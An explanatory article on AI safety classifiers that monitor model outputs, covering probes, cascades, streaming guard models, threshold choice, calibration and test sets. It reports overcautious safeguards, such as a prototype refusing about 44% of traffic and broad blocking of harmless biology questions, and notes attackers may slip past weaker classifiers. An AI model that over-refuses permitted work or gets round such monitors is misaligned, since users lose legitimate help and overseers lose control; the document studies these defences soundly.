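Fifteen errors are too few for a firm estimate, but a stronger model's mistakes would plausibly be harder to detect. The researchers judged the filter impractical as a safety mechanism because too many harmful errors remained. They didn't count the correct answers it replaced, so its false-positive rate could also be high.

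The monitored model can also do the judging itself, as in Anthropic's self-assessment.

### Probes

While the monitored model processes a token, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers called activations. A probe reads these instead of the text. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results, and turns the total into a probability:

p = σ(w · h + b), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

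Here h is the list of activations, w the list of weights and b a constant. The total w · h + b is again called a logit. A logit of −3 gives a score of 0.05, 0 gives 0.5, and 2 gives 0.88. Training finds the weights that give high scores to examples labelled violating and low scores to the rest. σ is the softmax for two options, so the guard model's score above equals σ(z_unsafe − z_safe).

The monitored model already computes its activations, so a probe adds very little computation. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham and colleagues estimate how much for a model with 46 layers and 4,096 activations per layer. A probe on every layer needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, or 21,000 times as many. Probing fewer layers would save a little more computation but worked less well in their tests.

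To use a probe, a developer needs access to the model's activations, which a company that rents a model through an API usually doesn't have. A probe also works only with the model it was trained on, so a model update can break it. Probes may lack some of a language model's ability to distinguish dangerous science from ordinary science. The probe in *Constitutional Classifiers++* flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did.

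### Retraining the last layers

A partly fine-tuned model is an option between a probe and a separate language model. It shares most of its layers with the monitored model, and the text passes through these shared layers once. The developer then sends the result through a retrained copy of the final layer or layers, which answers a short question about the text with "harmful" or "not". The original final layers are unchanged, so users still receive the same answers.

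This design can draw more complicated boundaries than a linear probe, but it takes more compute because the extra layer is much larger and the model also has to process the appended question. Like a linear probe, it needs access to the monitored model's internals.

### Anthropic's comparison with dedicated classifiers

In the 2025 Anthropic study *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues compared both designs with separate classifiers of four sizes. They trained all of them on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them attempts to get information about biological weapons. The test set contained about 6,500 harmful prompts, some from red-teamers, as well as harmless prompts, many of them near-misses.

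The classifiers read only prompts, so the results are only indirect evidence about output classifiers. The researchers chose prompts because the monitored model and the classifier then receive the same text, and because prompts account for most of the tokens a service processes.

The study tested three ways to turn a probe's readings of many tokens into one score. The mean-token probe averages the activations over the whole prompt before scoring them. The suffix probe appends a question about biological harm and reads the activations at the question's last token. The EMA probe scores every token and keeps an exponential moving average, in which each new value is half the current token's score and half the previous average. Its final score is the highest value the average reaches.

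Averaging methods give very different scores on long texts. If ten consecutive tokens in a 1,000-token text score 0.9 and the rest score 0.1, the mean-token probe gives about 0.11, while the moving average peaks at 0.90.

The researchers compared the classifiers by plotting recall against the false-positive rate and measuring the area under the curve. They used a logarithmic scale for false-positive rates from 0.1% to 10%, so the range below 1% counted for half of the result. A deployed classifier needs a false-positive rate in that range, which would have counted for only about 9% on a linear scale.

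| Classifier | Cost, as a share of the monitored model's computing | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| Mean-token probe | 0.1% (illustrative) | below a separate classifier costing 0.6% |
| EMA probe | 0.1% (illustrative) | between separate classifiers costing 2% and 9% |
| Suffix probe | 3% | about the same as the EMA probe |
| One retrained layer | 4.25% (illustrative) | about the same as a separate classifier costing 25% |

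Anthropic keeps its models' architecture secret, so three of the computing figures are only plausible substitutes for the real ones. But the mean-token and EMA probes clearly need far less computing than any of the separate classifiers. The suffix probe needs more than the two smallest classifiers, because the monitored model also has to process the appended question. Retraining 2, 4, 8 or 16 layers instead of one brought no clear improvement.

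The partly fine-tuned models did as well on the test set as some fully trained models, but had noticeably higher validation error, measured on held-out data of the same kind as the training data. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that the partly fine-tuned models benefit from being built on a larger model, which helps them with unfamiliar prompts. A developer who chose the design with the lowest validation error would have undervalued them.

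The red-teamers whose prompts are in the test set were attacking other models and did not know about these classifiers, so probes may do worse against people trying to defeat them.

### Scoring a response while the model writes it

An ordinary guard model scores finished text. To check a response during generation, a developer can resubmit the growing text every 32 tokens, but the model then reprocesses all the earlier tokens each time unless the developer stores the earlier computation. Without that storage, a 1,024-token response requires processing 16,896 tokens, over 16 times its length. A streaming classifier processes each token once and updates its score.

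Training one on labels for whole responses is awkward. If the same harmless opening appears in a response labelled harmful and in one labelled harmless, ordinary training pushes its score towards 0.5. To avoid this in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham and colleagues weight the error at each token t by the probe's current logit z at that point:

weight of token t = exp(z_t / τ) / sum of exp(z / τ) over all tokens

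The constant τ controls how much extra weight high logits get, and the researchers set it to 1. If a response has three scored positions with logits of −3, −3 and 2, the last gets about 99% of the weight. In a response labelled harmful, the probe is then barely penalised for giving the opening a low score. In a harmless response, a confident false flag gets most of the weight, which is appropriate because a single flag cuts off the answer. During training, the researchers also average the logits over 16 tokens so that one odd token can't determine the result.

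The Qwen team instead labeled individual tokens. It cut off violating responses at successive points and had several models continue them. If at least 85% of the continuations from a point were unsafe or controversial, a language-model judge checked whether the text so far was already unsafe, without guessing what came next. The first token that met both conditions marked the start of the harm. The streaming version of Qwen3Guard adds small classification layers to the end of a Qwen3 model and raises a flag only when two tokens in a row are classified as unsafe or controversial.

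The classifier that reads text as it is generated has an average F1 on English responses 1.9 to 2.8 points lower than the versions that read the finished text. In a test on 813 responses, its first flag fell in the sentence that people had marked as the start of the harm about 86% of the time. When the text also included the model's reasoning, the classifier detected the harm within 128 tokens in about 67% of cases.

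Recall needs a more careful definition for a streaming classifier, because a flag may come after the user has already read the harmful instructions. In their tests on stored conversations, Cunningham and colleagues count a harmful response as caught if the classifier flags it at any point, even on the last line. They note that this may understate how often attacks succeed.

### Cascades and the ceiling on recall

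A cascade screens everything with a cheap classifier and sends what it flags to a stronger one. If the system acts only when both stages raise a flag, its recall is a product:

recall of the cascade = recall of stage 1 × recall of stage 2 on what it receives

If the first stage has 97% recall and the second has 95% recall on the responses it receives, the cascade's recall is 0.97 × 0.95, or about 92%. Out of 1,000 violating responses, the first stage misses 30 and the second misses about 48 of the remaining 970. Even a perfect second stage could not raise the cascade's recall above 97%.

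The second stage's 95% recall has to be measured on the responses that reach it. Suppose instead that the stronger classifier catches 95% of all violating responses when working alone, missing 50 of the 1,000. The cascade then catches 950 if the 30 responses dropped by the first stage are all among those 50, and 920 if none of them are. It therefore misses more when its two stages make different mistakes. A developer who labels only what reaches the second stage won't see this loss, because the sample excludes the 30 dropped responses.

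Both stages also have to flag a harmless text for it to become a false alarm. In their study of prompts, Cunningham and colleagues found that some cascades did slightly better than the strong classifier alone, because a first stage with a low threshold removed more false alarms than correct flags. They warn that this gain may disappear if attackers find it easier to get past the weaker classifier.

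They calculate total compute as the first stage's compute plus f times the second stage's, where f is the share of harmless traffic that moves on to the second stage. If the first stage is a probe that uses 0.1% of the monitored model's compute, the second stage uses as much as the monitored model, and f is 5%, the total is 5.1% of the monitored model's compute. Their best first stages, the EMA probe and the single retrained layer, cut compute more than tenfold with no significant loss in performance.

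The first stage can also use an embedding model instead of activations. An embedding model turns a text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and texts with similar meanings get similar embeddings. *Reflex-Guard* screens prompts with an embedding model that has only 33 million parameters and produces 384 numbers per text. *SafeHarbor* (2026), a system that screens requests to AI agents, uses embeddings to decide which requests can skip a check by a language model. A request skips the check only if a small network gives it a low probability of harm and it closely resembles a known harmless request. The similarity score is 1 − d²/2, where d is the distance between the two embeddings. Requiring this resemblance should protect recall, because an unfamiliar request goes on to the language model even when the small network gives it a low probability of harm.

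Such a filter would suit Moltbook, a social network where every participant is an AI agent. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) reports over two million registered agents there. The site's operator presumably can't read the activations of the models behind them, and so can't use probes. Suppose the operator embedded a million posts and sent the 5% most similar to known violations to a guard model. The guard model would process 50,000 posts instead of a million. But if 100 of 1,000 violating posts used language unlike the known examples and fell outside that 5%, recall could not exceed 90% with any guard model.

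### How Constitutional Classifiers++ combines the designs

Cunningham and colleagues switched to an exchange classifier because the older pair of classifiers could miss harm that was clear only when the request and response were read together. They then tried two cascades to reduce the computation it required.

| System | Computing, relative to the older pair | Share of production traffic refused |
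|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 0.073% |
| Single exchange classifier | 150% | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two separate language models | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Probe first, then probe plus language model | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The first cascade screened all traffic with a small model that cost about a third as much to run as the second stage, and passed on roughly 10% of traffic. If running the second stage on all traffic would cost 100 units, the cascade spent about 33 on the first stage and 10 on the second, so screening took 77% of the spending. Much of the saving in the table came from an earlier update to the second-stage model and its software, which cut costs threefold.

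Replacing the small screening model with a probe removed most of the remaining compute overhead. The probe reads Claude Sonnet 4.5's activations during every exchange and passes about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5. About 110 exchanges are escalated for each one refused. This many false alarms is acceptable because users never notice when an exchange is escalated and then judged harmless.

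For an escalated exchange, the system combines the two logits:

final logit = 0.55 × probe logit + 0.45 × classifier logit

If the probe's logit is 1.0 and the classifier's is −2.0, the combined logit is −0.35, a score of 0.41. The probe alone would have given 0.73 and the classifier 0.12. Combining them helps because the errors of the probe and classifier overlap less than those of two separate language models. But the probe can also miss outputs that the classifier would catch, which reduces recall at the first stage, where the probe decides alone, so its threshold for escalation has to be low.

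Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the final system adds about 1% to computing on Claude Opus 4.0 traffic and refuses 0.05% of it, an 87% drop from the original system's 0.38%. In the table, however, the older design refused only 0.073% of traffic, so the drop is about a third, and the final system refuses slightly more than either of the two before it. The strongest argument for the final system is that it adds roughly a fortieth as much computing as the single exchange classifier. It also had the lowest rate of serious failures of the four systems in red-teaming.

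### Matching the design to the constraints

The choice of classifier depends most on whether the company can access the monitored model's internals. A company that buys outputs from another developer's model can use guard models, prompted classifiers and embeddings, because these need only text. A developer that runs its own model can also add a probe, which takes so little extra compute that it is worth trying as a first stage, even if a stronger classifier makes the final classification.

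For real-time blocking, the main limit is delay. A probe's score is ready almost as soon as the activations are, while a separate classifier must run at least once before it produces a score. *Reflex-Guard* puts the requirement for real-time systems at under 100 milliseconds, which is hard for a large prompted classifier to meet. When activations are unavailable, a small streaming guard model is the better choice. In offline review nobody is waiting, so a slow model with a long, detailed policy is practical, at least on a sample or on outputs that a less compute-intensive classifier has flagged.

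The cheapest option depends on the amount of traffic and the labels available. With a few thousand responses a day and a policy that changes every month, a prompted classifier is probably cheaper overall, because it needs labels only for testing. Fine-tuning a small guard model soon pays for itself when there are millions of responses and the policy is settled, because the cost of labelling and training is spread over many checks. A cascade saves even more at that volume, but the developer has to test the first stage's recall separately, using violating responses collected without relying on that stage's flags.

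## Setting the threshold and calibrating the scores

Most of the designs described so far produce a score, and the developer has to choose the threshold at which the system acts. Lowering this threshold can only add flags, so recall and the false-positive rate both rise or stay the same. The table shows an invented classifier at four thresholds, using the earlier example of a million responses a day with 1,000 violations. The row for 0.5 repeats the figures from that example.

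| Threshold | Recall | False-positive rate | Flags per day | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 60% | 0.1% | 1,599 | 37.5% |
| 0.7 | 80% | 0.4% | 4,796 | 16.7% |
| 0.5 | 90% | 1% | 10,890 | 8.3% |
| 0.2 | 97% | 5% | 50,920 | 1.9% |

As the threshold falls, each additional violating response caught comes with more false alarms. Lowering the threshold from 0.9 to 0.7 catches 200 more violating responses and adds about 3,000 false alarms, or about 15 per extra catch. Lowering it from 0.5 to 0.2 catches only 70 more and adds about 40,000 false alarms, or about 571 per extra catch.

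A ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots recall against the false-positive rate at every possible threshold. The area under it is the probability that a randomly chosen violating response scores higher than a randomly chosen acceptable one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. A precision-recall curve plots precision against recall and, unlike the ROC curve, changes with prevalence. On a test set where half the responses are violating, the invented classifier would have a precision of at least 95% at all four thresholds. A developer who looked only at the precision-recall curve from that test set might choose a threshold of 0.2, which would send 50,000 flags a day to the review queue.

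### Three ways to choose a threshold

One way to choose a threshold is to limit the false-positive rate and take the highest recall available within that limit. With a limit of 0.5%, the developer in the example would choose a threshold of 0.7 and get 80% recall. This suits systems that block responses, because the limit controls how many ordinary users lose a harmless answer. The false-positive rate is also easy to check, since harmless text is plentiful. But the resulting recall may still be too low.

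A developer can instead set a minimum recall and take the highest threshold that reaches it. If the target is 95% and there are 200 labelled violating responses, the classifier has to catch 190 of them, so the threshold goes at the 190th-highest score among them. A few odd or mislabelled examples near the bottom of that ranking can move the threshold a long way. This method suits severe harms and the first stage of a cascade, where a missed response never reaches the stronger classifier, but it may produce more false alarms than the developer can handle.

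The last way is to weigh the costs of the two kinds of error. Let p be the probability that a response is violating, C_FN the cost of missing a violating response and C_FP the cost of flagging an acceptable one. Leaving the response alone costs p × C_FN on average, and flagging it costs (1 − p) × C_FP. Flagging is cheaper when

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the system should flag any response with more than a 1% chance of being violating. Nobody can reliably estimate how much worse it is to miss a response with nerve agent instructions than to flag a harmless one, but every choice of threshold implies an estimate. Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.2 in the example makes sense only if a miss is at least 571 times as bad as a false alarm.

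Researchers often avoid the question by choosing the threshold with the highest F1, a score that combines precision and recall. *ProbGuard* (Huang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) sets thresholds this way to compare several safeguards. The threshold chosen depends heavily on the share of violating examples in the data. Of the four thresholds in the table, 0.2 has the highest F1 (0.96) on a test set where half the examples are violations, but the lowest on the day's traffic, where 0.9 has the highest (0.46).

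### Separate limits for different harmless texts

The 2025 version of Anthropic's weapons classifiers is a good example of the first method. It had one classifier for inputs and one for outputs, so Sharma and colleagues had to choose two thresholds together. They tried different combinations and kept the one that blocked the largest share of a set of attacks on the model, provided that the whole system stayed within three limits:

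- On conversations of several turns from WildChat, a public collection of people's conversations with ChatGPT, the classifiers could add at most 0.5 percentage points to the false-positive rate of the unguarded model.
- On single-turn WildChat requests, the total false-positive rate could be at most 5%.
- On OR-Bench, a test of whether models refuse harmless requests that look harmful, the classifiers could add at most 5 percentage points.

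Suppose four pairs of thresholds gave the following results. The numbers are invented.

| Input / output threshold | Multi-turn, added | Single-turn, total | OR-Bench, added | Attacks blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 / 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.0% | 1.5 | 88% |
| 0.7 / 0.8 | 0.4 | 2.6% | 4.1 | 94% |
| 0.7 / 0.6 | 0.4 | 3.1% | 5.8 | 96% |
| 0.5 / 0.6 | 0.8 | 4.4% | 7.0 | 97% |

The rule selects 0.7 / 0.8. The next pair blocks more attacks but exceeds the OR-Bench limit.

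Separate limits keep a large set of easy texts from hiding a problem with hard ones. If a classifier wrongly flagged 0.2% of 9,000 ordinary conversations and 30% of 1,000 harmless near-misses, its overall false-positive rate would be 3.2%, which would pass a single limit of 5%. But separate limits protect only the kinds of text they cover. None of the three limits was specific to chemistry, and the finished classifiers raised the false-positive rate more on chemistry questions than on general traffic.

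The output classifier scores a response at every token and stops the response as soon as one score passes the threshold. A long response therefore has more chances of a false alarm than a short one, so the developer has to measure the false-positive rate over whole responses, not single tokens. Sharma and colleagues first trained on each token's own score, then gradually switched to the highest score so far, because that score determines whether the system stops the response.

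An earlier prototype, tuned for robustness, refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai. When the researchers applied their improved method to the same weapons policy, the false-positive rate was about 1.74%, and fewer attacks succeeded in a sample of the red-teamers' prompts. Raising the threshold alone could have reduced refusals, but it could not also have blocked more attacks. The researchers reset the thresholds, but they also expanded the list of harmless topics and varied the training examples more, which gave them a better classifier with a different ROC curve. The improvement in robustness is less certain than the drop in refusals, because the red-teamers had aimed their attacks at the prototype.

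### When a score is a probability

Setting the threshold by a limit on recall or false positives requires only that the classifier rank responses well. The cost rule compares the score with a probability, so it also requires calibrated scores. For example, about 80% of responses scored around 0.8 should be violating.

The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error (ECE). The developer sorts labelled responses into bins by score and compares the average score in each bin with the share of responses that are violating:

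ECE = sum over bins of (n_b / n) × |average score in bin b − share violating in bin b|

Here n_b is the number of responses in bin b and n is the total. Take 1,000 responses in three bins:

| Bin | Responses | Average score | Share violating | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 600 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Middle | 100 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| High | 300 | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.20 |

The ECE is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0.20 = 0.10. Some papers instead bin by confidence in the verdict and compare that confidence with the share of correct verdicts. A score of 0.02 then counts as 98% confidence in "safe".

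ECE weights each bin by its size, so it can be very low on live traffic even when the high scores are badly wrong. The 10,890 flagged responses in the example are only 1.1% of all responses. If their average score were 0.9, the gap between that score and their precision of 8.3% would add just 0.009 to the ECE.

Two other measures calculate an error for each response separately, then average the errors. For the Brier score, the error is (score − label)², where the label is 1 for a violating response and 0 for an acceptable one. For negative log-likelihood (NLL), it is −ln(q), where q is the probability the classifier gave to the correct label. An acceptable response scored 0.6 adds 0.36 to the Brier total and 0.92 to the NLL total. At a score of 0.99, it adds 0.98 and 4.6, so a confident mistake raises NLL much more. Both measures also improve when the classifier ranks responses better, so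 a better value doesn't always mean better calibration.

A classifier can be good at ranking responses but badly calibrated, or the reverse. If a developer divides calibrated scores by ten, the ranking and the ROC curve stay the same, but the scores are far too low as probabilities. A classifier that scores every response 0.001 is perfectly calibrated on traffic with one violation per thousand, but it is useless because it can't tell violations from other responses.

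Temperature scaling is a simple way to correct overconfident scores. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues recommended it in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017). It divides every logit z by the same positive constant T:

score = σ(z / T)

The developer picks the temperature T that gives the lowest negative log-likelihood (NLL) on labelled examples held back from training. Dividing a logit of 4 by T = 2 lowers the score from 0.98 to 0.88. Scaling doesn't change the ranking of responses or the ROC curve, but the developer has to adjust the threshold to match the new scores. If the threshold stays at 0.8 after scaling with T = 2, the classifier flags only responses that originally scored above 0.94, and recall falls.

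### Correcting for rare violations

Temperature scaling leaves a score of 0.5 at 0.5 whatever the value of T. It therefore can't fix the most common fault in a safety classifier's probabilities, which is that the training data contained far more violations than real traffic does. That correction uses odds, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it isn't:

corrected odds = score odds × (traffic odds / training odds)

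Suppose half the examples in the classifier's training data were violations, so the training odds were 1. A score of 0.8 means odds of 0.8 / 0.2, or 4. In traffic with one violation per thousand responses, the odds of a violation are 1 to 999. Multiplying these odds by 4 gives corrected odds of 4 / 999, a probability of about 0.4%.

| Score learned on half-violating data | Probability at 1 violation in 1,000 |
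|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1% |
| 0.8 | 0.4% |
| 0.99 | 9.0% |
| 0.999 | 50% |
| 0.9999 | 91% |

The same correction subtracts ln(999), or about 6.9, from every logit. Under the cost rule, if a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the developer should flag responses with a corrected probability above 1%, which means an original score above 0.91. Applying the 1% threshold to the uncorrected scores would flag far more harmless text. The correction keeps the ranking of the scores, so it doesn't change which responses are flagged if the developer sets the threshold from a false-positive limit.

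The formula assumes that only the proportions differ between the training data and the traffic. But harmless training examples often include many deliberate near-misses, while most harmless traffic looks nothing like a violation, so a score of 0.8 might be stronger evidence of a violation than the formula allows. The developer also has to estimate prevalence. If the true figure were one in 10,000, a score of 0.8 would mean a 0.04% chance of a violation. It's therefore worth labelling a random sample of live responses that scored near the threshold and counting the violations.

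### How well calibrated current guard models are

In *Safety Reconstructed*, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) cite a 2024 study by Liu and colleagues, *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, as evidence that guard models are overconfident under attack and miscalibrated when the responses come from a different model. They argue that a guard model trained only to predict the word "safe" or "unsafe" can learn to react to a few alarming words. In their tests, the phrase "credit card details" could push several guard models almost at once to near-certainty that a request was unsafe.

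Their alternative, LLaDA-Guard, starts from a language model that learned to fill in hidden words. To judge a response, it hides some of the words and predicts them twice, once on the assumption that the response is unsafe and once on the assumption that it is safe. The score is the difference:

s = ln P(response | request, unsafe) − ln P(response | request, safe)

To compute s, the classifier by default hides 15% of the tokens at a time and averages the results of three random selections for each label. If the words are easier to predict under "unsafe" than under "safe", s is positive and the classifier flags the response. σ(s) is the estimated probability that the response is unsafe, assuming that safe and unsafe texts are equally common, as they were in the 40,000 training examples. In traffic with one violation per thousand responses, s would have to reach 6.9, rather than 0, for the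 probability to be 50%.

Lek and colleagues compared LLaDA-Guard with 12 other guard models, and the table shows five of the 13. AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, measures ranking, while F1 uses a threshold of 0.5. Both are averages over six test sets. The first ECE column is an average over those six sets and a set of harmless prompts. The last ECE column is an average over only the three sets of responses, calculated from the published figures. All values are multiplied by 100.

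| Guard model | AUPRC | F1 | ECE, all seven sets | ECE, responses only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-Guard 8B | 92.7 | 84.9 | 8.8 | 7.0 |
| WildGuard 7B | 92.7 | 84.8 | 10.9 | 6.9 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 94.1 | 82.8 | 13.8 | 8.9 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 87.3 | 78.1 | 9.5 | 12.2 |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 77.3 | 35.3 | 19.8 | 28.6 |

Qwen3Guard is the best of the five at ranking texts but has a higher calibration error than LLaDA-Guard, WildGuard or Llama Guard 3 over all seven sets. Lek and colleagues emphasise that LLaDA-Guard has the lowest overall calibration error of all 13, but most of its lead over WildGuard comes from prompts. The two are level on responses, which are what an output classifier judges. It's also unclear how much of the lead comes from the new scoring method. The method beat a direct verdict from the same model on AUPRC and F1, but the researchers didn't report calibration for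 that comparison.

A classifier can rank responses well and still perform badly at its default threshold. On one set of responses, about half of them unsafe, ShieldGemma 2B had an AUPRC of 90.9 but an F1 of only 26.2 at the default threshold of 0.5. If nearly all of its flags were correct, that F1 implies a recall of about 15%. Most of the unsafe responses must have scored below 0.5 while still tending to score higher than the safe ones. A lower threshold would have caught many more of them without retraining, so the low F1 alone is not a good reason to reject the model.

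These errors were measured on test sets with far more harmful material than ordinary traffic. A guard model with an ECE of 7% on such a set still needs the correction for prevalence before its scores can be treated as probabilities on ordinary traffic.

### Estimating the risk of an unfinished response

Calibration means something slightly different when the classifier reads a response that the model is still writing. The same ten-token opening might lead to a refusal or to harmful instructions, so neither "safe" nor "unsafe" is a correct label for it. ProbGuard, built by Huang and colleagues, instead estimates the probability that the finished response will be unsafe.

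To create each training target for ProbGuard, the researchers stopped a model after 5 to 15 tokens and had it continue from that point 16 times. A judge model trained for this task labelled each continuation, and the target was the share it labelled unsafe. Four unsafe continuations out of 16, for example, gave a target of 0.25. The researchers then trained ProbGuard to predict this share from the request and the 50 most likely tokens at each step up to the stopping point, with their probabilities. This input includes likely alternatives to the tokens the model wrote.

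Sixteen continuations give only a rough estimate of an opening's risk. If the true risk is 25%, the estimate will typically be off by about 11 percentage points. Using 128 continuations instead of 16 changed the targets for 3.6% of the openings from safe to unsafe or the reverse.

Huang and colleagues tested ProbGuard on three monitored models and three sets of prompts, stopping each response after ten tokens. For Qwen3-8B on one of the sets, ProbGuard's Brier score was 0.014, against 0.115 for the streaming version of Qwen3Guard. They claim the best calibration in all nine combinations, but in one, another system, ShieldHead, had a slightly lower ECE (0.094 against 0.099). These Brier scores measure error against a share of continuations instead of a yes-or-no label, so they are not comparable with those in *Safety Reconstructed*.

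The comparison also favours ProbGuard because it was the only system trained to predict these targets, while most of the others were built to judge the text they are given. The targets also include the judge's mistakes. On one labelled set, the judge classified 5.8% of safe responses as unsafe. At that error rate, an opening that never led to anything harmful would still get an average target of about 0.06, which is a serious problem for a developer whose cost rule gives a threshold of 1%. All the training prompts were harmful, so a developer would also need to check the probabilities on ordinary requests.

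### How Anthropic moved the line for Claude Fable 5

For the June launch of Claude Fable 5, Anthropic tuned the safeguards conservatively, and they triggered in under 5% of sessions on average. Flagged requests went to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model. A false alarm therefore harms the user less than a refusal would, which lowers C_FP and, under the cost rule, the threshold. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the blogger thezvi defends the broad filters on similar grounds, arguing that without them Anthropic would not have released Fable and users would have had the weaker model 100% of the time instead of 5%.

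The launch also showed that the right threshold depends on what users can see. Anthropic had planned to weaken Fable's help with rival model development without telling users, and estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic. After protests, it made these interventions visible. Anthropic warned that visible safeguards are easier to work around, so keeping them robust would mean more false positives until the classifiers improved. It was also adjusting the biology and cybersecurity classifiers to trigger less often on harmless requests. By the time Understanding AI published its article, the question "What is protein?" no longer triggered a switch.

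A much larger change in August cut switches to a weaker model on biology queries by about 85% in Anthropic's own tests, according to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). At launch, Anthropic had deliberately blocked almost all biology, including a "safety margin" of requests that were very likely harmless, such as everyday health questions. The update let many of these through but still blocked virology, toxicology and molecular design, because work in these fields can serve both medicine and weapons.

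The 85% came from retraining the classifier, not from raising its threshold. Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules to describe harmless uses in detail, then used them to produce new training data. A higher threshold alone would probably have let through more dangerous requests along with the health questions. Anthropic checked that the new classifier "would still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research, but the announcement includes no recall figure for either version, so we can't tell whether recall fell.

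Policy changes are even harder to separate from threshold changes. Fable 5.1, released in September, is allowed to look for vulnerabilities in source code, which the earlier safeguards blocked. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that the new cybersecurity safeguards produce 60% fewer false positives, and elsewhere that they produce about 60% fewer interventions per session in its coding tool, Claude Code. These are different measures. Suppose the old system blocked 1,000 requests, of which 200 were attacks, 500 were harmless and 300 asked the model to find vulnerabilities in source code. Allowing the last group cuts interventions by 30% without changing the classifier's accuracy on the rest. Those 300 blocks were correct under the old policy and would be false positives only under the new one. To isolate the effect of a new threshold, a developer has to score the old and new settings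 on the same examples with the same labels.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 also describes a change in the other direction. Anthropic chose a wider safety margin for cybersecurity because the model is better at hacking, and the safeguards are still more likely to trigger than those on Claude Opus 5. The cost rule supports this, since a missed request does more damage when a more capable model answers it. If C_FN doubles, a probability threshold of 1% falls to about 0.5%. A developer can widen the margin by lowering the threshold or by labelling near-misses as violations in training, and the card doesn't specify which Anthropic did. The new classifiers reached the maximum recall in Anthropic's test of harmful cybersecurity requests, so the test can't show whether a narrower margin would have been enough.

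## Scoring the classifier on a labelled test set

Once the developer has fixed the threshold, they run the classifier on labelled responses and count how many of the violating ones it catches. The resulting recall figure applies only to that set, and another set can give a very different figure for the same classifier. *RealGuard* (2026), a paper on a new guard model, reports a recall of 52.5% over five public sets of responses for Llama Guard 4, Meta's 12-billion-parameter guard model. Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia (2026) measured 82.3% for the same model in *BELLS-O*, an independent comparison of safety filters.

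### Assembling the test set

Waibl and colleagues built their own test set because existing collections contain few genuinely harmful responses. They took 300 ordinary requests and 1,000 harmful ones, 100 for each of ten kinds of harm. An uncensored model wrote a response to each request, and a second model reworded the responses. One of the researchers then read 200 of the harmful request-response pairs and all 300 harmless ones.

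Several of these choices affect the measured recall. The researchers left out borderline cases, which are presumably the ones classifiers miss most often, so recall will tend to be higher than on a set that includes them. They also gave every kind of harm the same weight, however common it is in practice. Harmful requests are always paired with harmful responses and ordinary requests with harmless ones, so a classifier that judged only the request could get a perfect score. The set has no refusals of harmful requests, so it can't be used to test whether a classifier mistakes refusals for violations. That mistake is plausible, because Lek and colleagues found that the prompt changed WildGuard's verdict on a response in about 30% of cases, against 6% for their own LLaDA-Guard.

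Using one model to write the examples can also favour classifiers related to it. In an early run on the matching set of 1,100 harmful requests, ministral-3b, a small general model from the French company Mistral, had the highest recall by a wide margin, at about 97%. An uncensored Mistral model had written 380 of those requests. After Waibl and colleagues had another model paraphrase the 380, ministral-3b's recall fell to 94%, while the other classifiers' scores barely moved. The rest of the set was unchanged, so ministral-3b's recall on the 380 must have fallen by roughly nine percentage points. The same uncensored model wrote the entire response set. Those responses were also paraphrased, but the set has no human-written responses to compare them with, so some of the advantage may remain.

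A developer building a private test set should collect violating responses without relying on the classifier's own flags, because the classifier would have 100% recall on a set made only of responses it had flagged. The developer should keep harmless near-misses in a separate group, as when setting the threshold. A developer who expands the data by translating or paraphrasing it has to split it into training and test sets first. Otherwise the same request may appear in the training set in English and in the test set in French.

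The developer also has to choose the threshold on data other than the test set. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026), which describes an output classifier for several languages, estimates that tuning the threshold separately for each public test set adds about three points to average F1. A deployed classifier can't benefit from this, because user conversations aren't labelled with the test set they resemble.

### The main public sets

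Most papers on guard models use some of the following sets. The sizes and shares come from *HaloGuard 2.0*, and the last column is calculated from them.

| Test set | Responses | Share violating | Number violating |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeRLHF | 5,978 | 55.2% | 3,300 |
| BeaverTails | 3,021 | 57.4% | 1,734 |
| WildGuardTest | 1,689 | 16.7% | 282 |
| Aegis 2.0 | 813 | 48.5% | 394 |
| XSTest-Response | 446 | 17.5% | 78 |
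| HarmBench | 400 | 50.0% | 200 |
| PolyGuardPrompts (17 languages) | 29,053 | 16.6% | 4,823 |

Alpaca-7B, a small chatbot from 2023, generated the responses in BeaverTails, and crowdworkers labelled them. SafeRLHF has two responses to each question, generated by Alpaca and later models in the same family, and people working with a language model labelled them. Aegis 2.0 combines human labels with labels from a panel of language models. People labelled WildGuardTest. HarmBench and XSTest-Response contain answers from several models. The prompts in HarmBench are harmful requests, while those in XSTest-Response are a mixture of dangerous questions and questions that only sound dangerous.

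SafeRLHF and BeaverTails account for 84% of the violating responses in the six English sets. Recall pooled across all six therefore mostly measures how well a classifier detects violating responses from one family of small, old models. Current models may write differently.

PolyGuardPrompts seems to be a translation of WildGuardTest, since it has 1,709 conversations in each of 17 languages and almost the same share of violations. Its 4,823 violating responses are about 284 conversations repeated in 17 languages. They are useful for comparing languages but are much weaker evidence about recall than 4,823 separate conversations would be.

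### Published scores

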